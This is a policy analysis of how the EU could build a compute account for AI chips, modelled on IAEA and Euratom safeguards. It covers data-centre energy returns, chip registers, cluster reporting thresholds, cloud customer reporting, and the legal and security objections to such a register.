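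Probably the most damaging criticism comes from *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The IAEA's authority depends on physical verification, in which inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of nuclear material. Inspectors of AI capabilities would have nothing similar to measure. An agency that copied the IAEA's structure without solving this problem would lack the knowledge that makes a safeguards authority credible.

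This could happen with the AI Act, because a figure such as 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP looks like an entry in a ledger, and an official might mistake it for a measure of danger. Ansari raises a related problem, that people can copy a trained model's parameters without any of the physical obstacles to moving nuclear material. Checking that every chip in the account was still in place would not reveal that someone had stolen a model.

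In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield replies to critics that although a finished model is intangible, developing one takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. Ansari finds that AI chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, can be quantified, and come from concentrated supply chains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that high-end AI chips are better suited to accounting than data, algorithms or skilled staff because they are specialised and take up a lot of space. An inspector can track them without looking into much unrelated activity.

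Both sides seem right about different things. Accounting can show who had the means to train a large model and whether they have explained how they used their chips, but it cannot show whether the model is dangerous.

Some of the usual objections also matter less inside the EU, because the Commission can already fine companies under the AI Act, while the IAEA depends on the consent of states and cannot enforce its own findings. Euratom is therefore a more useful model for Europe than the IAEA is for the world, though the EU's small share of AI chips limits how much a European account could cover.

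Supporters of the analogy sometimes credit safeguards with too much. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ramiah and colleagues cite the exposure of Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s and of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. Both were successes for the IAEA, but the Iranian facilities were not in the accounts, so accounting alone would not have found them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that export controls are also separate from safeguards and are applied by states and groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A compute account would likewise record who holds chips without stopping anyone from buying more.

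Hatz defends the analogy more modestly, arguing that it can supply useful concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even where the two technologies differ. The compute balance is a fair example, since a term such as idle time is easy to overlook until someone tries to balance the accounts.

Belfield also notes that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and grew into today's system over decades. The AI Act's narrow duty to notify might grow in the same way. But the IAEA inspected nuclear facilities from the start and only had to add more of them. The AI Act's notifications cover models, so adding more of them will not give the Commission a count of the chips.

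## What would turn the notifications into a regional compute account?

A count of chips would have to come from the people who own, house and sell them, and the AI Act's rules on models place no duties on these people. The Commission would also need to know where the data centres are, who uses the chips, and how that use changes from month to month. Existing laws and proposals, most of which have other aims such as saving energy, could supply some of these records.

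### Facilities: the EU's data-centre returns

The EU already has the beginnings of a register of facilities. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data-centre operators to disclose their energy use, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what they report. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must file a return by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. They must file separately for each site and for each data centre on a shared campus.

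This 500-kilowatt limit is low enough for a compute account. If an H100 and its share of the server need 1.25 kilowatts, a site at the limit could run 400 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take two years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 could do it in 29 days but would need 12.5 megawatts. Any site in the EU that could train a systemic-risk model within a few months should therefore already be filing returns.

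| Subject | What the operator reports | Value for a compute account |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date | A register of facilities |
| Size | Installed power of the computing equipment, and floor area | An upper limit on the number of chips |
| Energy | Kilowatt-hours for the year, with computing equipment shown separately | An upper limit on chip-hours |
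| Server capacity | A benchmark score for the servers in place on 31 December | Little, because the benchmark is for ordinary servers |
| AI chips, customers and workloads | Nothing | None |

The missing customers are a particular problem in colocation centres, where companies rent space for their own servers. The operator may have to ask these companies for their figures, which the regulation lets it collect anonymously.

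Energy figures cannot fill these gaps. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, a site with 10,000 H100s uses about 123 gigawatt-hours a year. A 29-day training run at the Act's threshold uses 9.7 gigawatt-hours, or 8% of that total. The return would look much the same if the chips had been used to answer customers' questions for those 29 days. Ansari adds that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Experiments that did identify training relied on rapid changes in power, which an annual total does not show.

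The returns could still expose some false claims. A site with 2 megawatts of installed equipment could have held at most about 1,600 H100s, so a provider that told the AI Office it had trained a model on 10,000 of them there would be wrong.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which can see every return. The regulation describes the data as a basis for "planning and decision making", so the Office could probably use them to locate the large sites. It would be harder to use them as evidence against a company, because operators supply them for sustainability ratings. The public sees only national and EU totals, including the number of sites above 10 megawatts.

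The more immediate problem is that most operators have not reported. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* says that the first official assessment, in July 2025, found an average response rate of 36%, and that no country could give full information on how many data centres it had. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* adds that some member states submitted nothing and that much of the data was missing or poor. The response rate counts data centres rather than chips, so coverage of large AI clusters could be better or worse than 36%.

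The European Commission has been revising the rules. Its March draft, *Establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), would add automatic error checks and let operators report on data centres still under construction. Such early reporting resembles Euratom's advance declarations, except that it would be voluntary. The draft would also exempt sites that exclusively serve defence and civil protection, and have the Commission consider audits of the data by March 2029. The Commission published a revised version on 2 July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. A few days later, a spokesperson expected adoption "in the coming weeks", according to Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres*, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted it.

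### Chips: a proposed law and a possible register

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill it proposed on 3 June, comes closer to addressing compute itself. Article 15 would require the Commission to monitor the compute capacity available in the EU, the demand for data-centre capacity and the gap between them. But the article does not define a unit for compute or require operators to report anything. The Commission could meet its duty with market research and an EU-wide estimate, which would not help it check any particular company.

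The bill aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to reduce dependence on three non-EU companies that hold over 70% of the European cloud market. It would also require cloud companies that want to sell more sensitive services to public bodies to give independent auditors access to relevant data and premises. The auditors would look mainly at foreign control and continuity of service, but a similar audit could include counting chips.

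Parliament and the member states' governments have an equal say over the bill, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* page. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published its *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The EU usually takes well over a year to pass laws of this size, so the bill is unlikely to apply before late 2027.

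A chip register would be more useful than an EU-wide estimate. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register in 2024. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to it. Those reports and operators' own counts would be two independent records, like those Euratom has for nuclear shipments.

Suppose an operator starts the year with 8,000 H100s, reports buying 3,000 and scraps 500, so it should end the year with 10,500. If sellers report delivering 4,000 chips to it, the register shows a discrepancy of 1,000. At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s can perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is enough for a hidden training run at the Act's threshold.

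Few sellers would need to report, because the AI chip industry is so concentrated. *Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Daan Juijn for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80% to 95%. Resellers and second-hand dealers would be harder to cover.

Juijn opposes tracking every chip because he thinks it would seriously violate privacy. This objection is strong against a register that includes researchers' desktop machines, but much weaker against one limited to large data centres. Operators could report the number of chips of each type at each site and keep the serial numbers for inspectors.

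The Commission might be able to get an annual count of AI chips without a new law. The directive lets it set sustainability indicators by delegated act, and operators already report their server capacity. A chip count would help explain how much work a data centre does for its electricity. A monthly count intended mainly for AI supervision would be much harder to justify on energy grounds.

### Clusters and customers: the American precedent

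The United States briefly tried to collect reports on both models and clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. It also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large cluster to report its location and computing power, whether or not they developed AI models. The interim threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

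The two American limits are well matched, because a cluster at the cluster limit would take 29 days to reach the training limit of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. A cluster limit matched to the EU's training threshold in the same way would be 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s.

Any such limit would have to specify the number format. Juijn equates the American limit with more than 50,000 H100s, based on the chips' speed with 8-bit numbers. At their 16-bit speed, it takes about 100,000 to reach the same limit. If the rule didn't specify the format, two owners with identical clusters could reach different conclusions about whether they had to report.

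Much of the American system never got beyond proposals. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Until then, the government had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it demand information from industry, to get reports from leading developers. The department had also run a pilot survey.

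Ansari concludes that the order showed that compute reporting is administratively workable. That seems generous, since the system lasted only 15 months and never had final rules for regular reporting, but the order did show that a government could define a reportable cluster in a few lines. California's 2025 law and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 operations to decide which models they cover, but neither requires owners to register clusters.

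The EU could ask cloud companies for less than the American proposals did. Ansari describes a scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The company would not need to inspect the customer's data or code.

A training run at the EU's threshold takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If cloud companies had to report customers who bought at least half that amount, a customer could avoid a report by buying 2.3 million hours from each of three companies. The Commission could catch this by setting a much lower reporting limit and adding up each customer's purchases across companies, if the companies verified who their customers were. Subsidiaries and resellers would make the matching difficult. Companies that train on their own chips would not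 appear in these reports, so the Commission would still need reports from cluster owners.

### Use over time: starting with public machines

Among the missing records, those of monthly chip use have the least support in existing law. No current EU law or proposal provides for regular reporting of how chip-hours are divided among training, serving customers, research and idle time.

The AI Act could supply part of what is needed. Article 53 lets the Commission adopt delegated acts that set methods for measuring training compute and energy, and that amend the list of documents providers must keep. The Commission could therefore require every provider to document chip-days and the place of training. But according to LexisNexis, the Commission gave energy reporting, among other items, a lower priority in its internal plan for 2026.

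Publicly funded computers would be an easier place to start, because the EU can set conditions in its funding contracts. It finances supercomputers with member states through a body called EuroHPC, and plans AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The operators could agree to provide an initial count of their chips, monthly chip-hours for each project, and access for inspectors. Supercomputing centres already allocate time by project, so they should have most of these records.

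Juijn suggested that the AI Office and EuroHPC use these machines to develop common standards for reporting hardware and training runs. The Cloud and AI Development Act would make such standards more useful. Under its Article 9, the EU would at least match the computing resources that member states contribute to certain advanced AI projects, as far as its own capacity allows, so someone would have to count those contributions in a common unit.

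Public machines would mainly serve to test the method, since they would make up only a small part of the account. Juijn counted some 32,000 AI chips in eight EuroHPC supercomputers in 2024, less than 2% of the 1.8 million that Microsoft reportedly wanted by the end of that year. Gigafactories would increase the public share. In a year, one with 100,000 H100s could perform roughly as many operations as it took to train all 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list. But private investors will pay for part of the gigafactories and may resist conditions that their competitors do not face.

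### Objections to a register

The reports would cost companies little compared with their equipment, although cost would probably be their first complaint. By Juijn's estimate, €500 million buys about 20,000 H100s, so a cluster of 10,000 costs around €250 million. Two full-time employees at €100,000 each would add less than 0.1% of that a year. The Commission's own capacity is a more serious constraint. It expects to need 25 full-time staff for the whole Cloud and AI Development Act, 15 of them redeployed from other work. A register of 100 large sites, each reporting monthly, would bring in 1,200 reports a year. Software could do most of the checking, but officials would have to pursue operators who did not file, which nobody has done effectively for the energy returns.

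The need to protect trade secrets is a better argument against the register. Monthly chip counts would show competitors how fast a company was expanding, and customer records could reveal an unannounced model. The EU already keeps figures for individual sites confidential under its energy rules, and it could do the same with the records in a compute register.

A complete list of Europe's AI clusters, their chips and their customers, even a confidential one, would be valuable to thieves, spies and saboteurs. The locations of most large data centres are already known, but combining them with records of chips and customers would be new. The Commission could reduce the security risk by storing customer names separately from site data and leaving serial numbers with the operators. Exempting military sites, as Euratom does, would also protect sensitive locations but would leave a gap in the account.

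The EU also lacks an obvious legal basis for a safeguards system of this kind. Euratom's treaty explicitly tasks the Commission with checking nuclear material, but no EU treaty does this for compute. The Cloud and AI Development Act relies on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 173(3) allows the EU to support industry but not to harmonise national laws. Article 114 allows harmonisation if the aim is to improve the internal market. The Court of Justice enforced that condition in 2000, when it annulled a ban on tobacco advertising that went beyond what the article allowed.

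A register whose main purpose was national security would be legally vulnerable, because the treaties leave national security to member states. The Commission would have a stronger case if it presented the register as a way to enforce the AI Act evenly and to avoid 27 different national registers. The AI Act itself rests mainly on Article 114.

None of this would bring American data centres into the account. Europe hosts so little of the world's AI compute that even a perfect European register would miss most training. The Commission can partly make up for this by using the notifications to ask every provider where it trained its model and how many chip-days it used. It could not easily check the answers or find out what else the same chips had been used for.

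Juijn proposed a more ambitious system. The EU and the United States would each collect reports on clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second and training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and share the most important information in a protected database open only to their enforcement agencies. Other G7 countries could join later. The proposal relied on the American order, so Europe would now need a new American law or a voluntary arrangement with the companies.

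### Which additions would help most

The table ranks the possible additions by how much each would contribute to an account of computing capacity in the EU. The ranking is a judgement, and the first two additions are of little use without each other.

| Addition | What it would contribute | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at each large site, with monthly changes | The capacity side of the balance | Yes, though energy rules might allow an annual count |
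| Monthly use of those chips | Other declared use and idle time | Yes, except at publicly funded sites |
| Large cloud customers | Who used rented chips, and runs split between companies | Yes |
| Complete data-centre returns | A register of sites and limits on their size | No, but national authorities must enforce the duty |
| Place of training and chip-days for each notified model | A link between models and sites, including sites abroad | No, though a binding rule needs a delegated act |
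| Reporting conditions for public computers | Full records for a small share of chips | No |

The Commission could begin with the last three now, which would help it prepare for the first two. Complete returns would show how many operators a chip register had to cover, and trials on public machines would show whether monthly reports can be made to balance. The Cloud and AI Development Act is probably the best opportunity to introduce the first two. Parliament or the member states could amend Article 15 to make operators of clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second report their chips and how they use them. Otherwise, the Commission will have a duty to monitor Europe's compute capacity but will depend on what operators choose to report.
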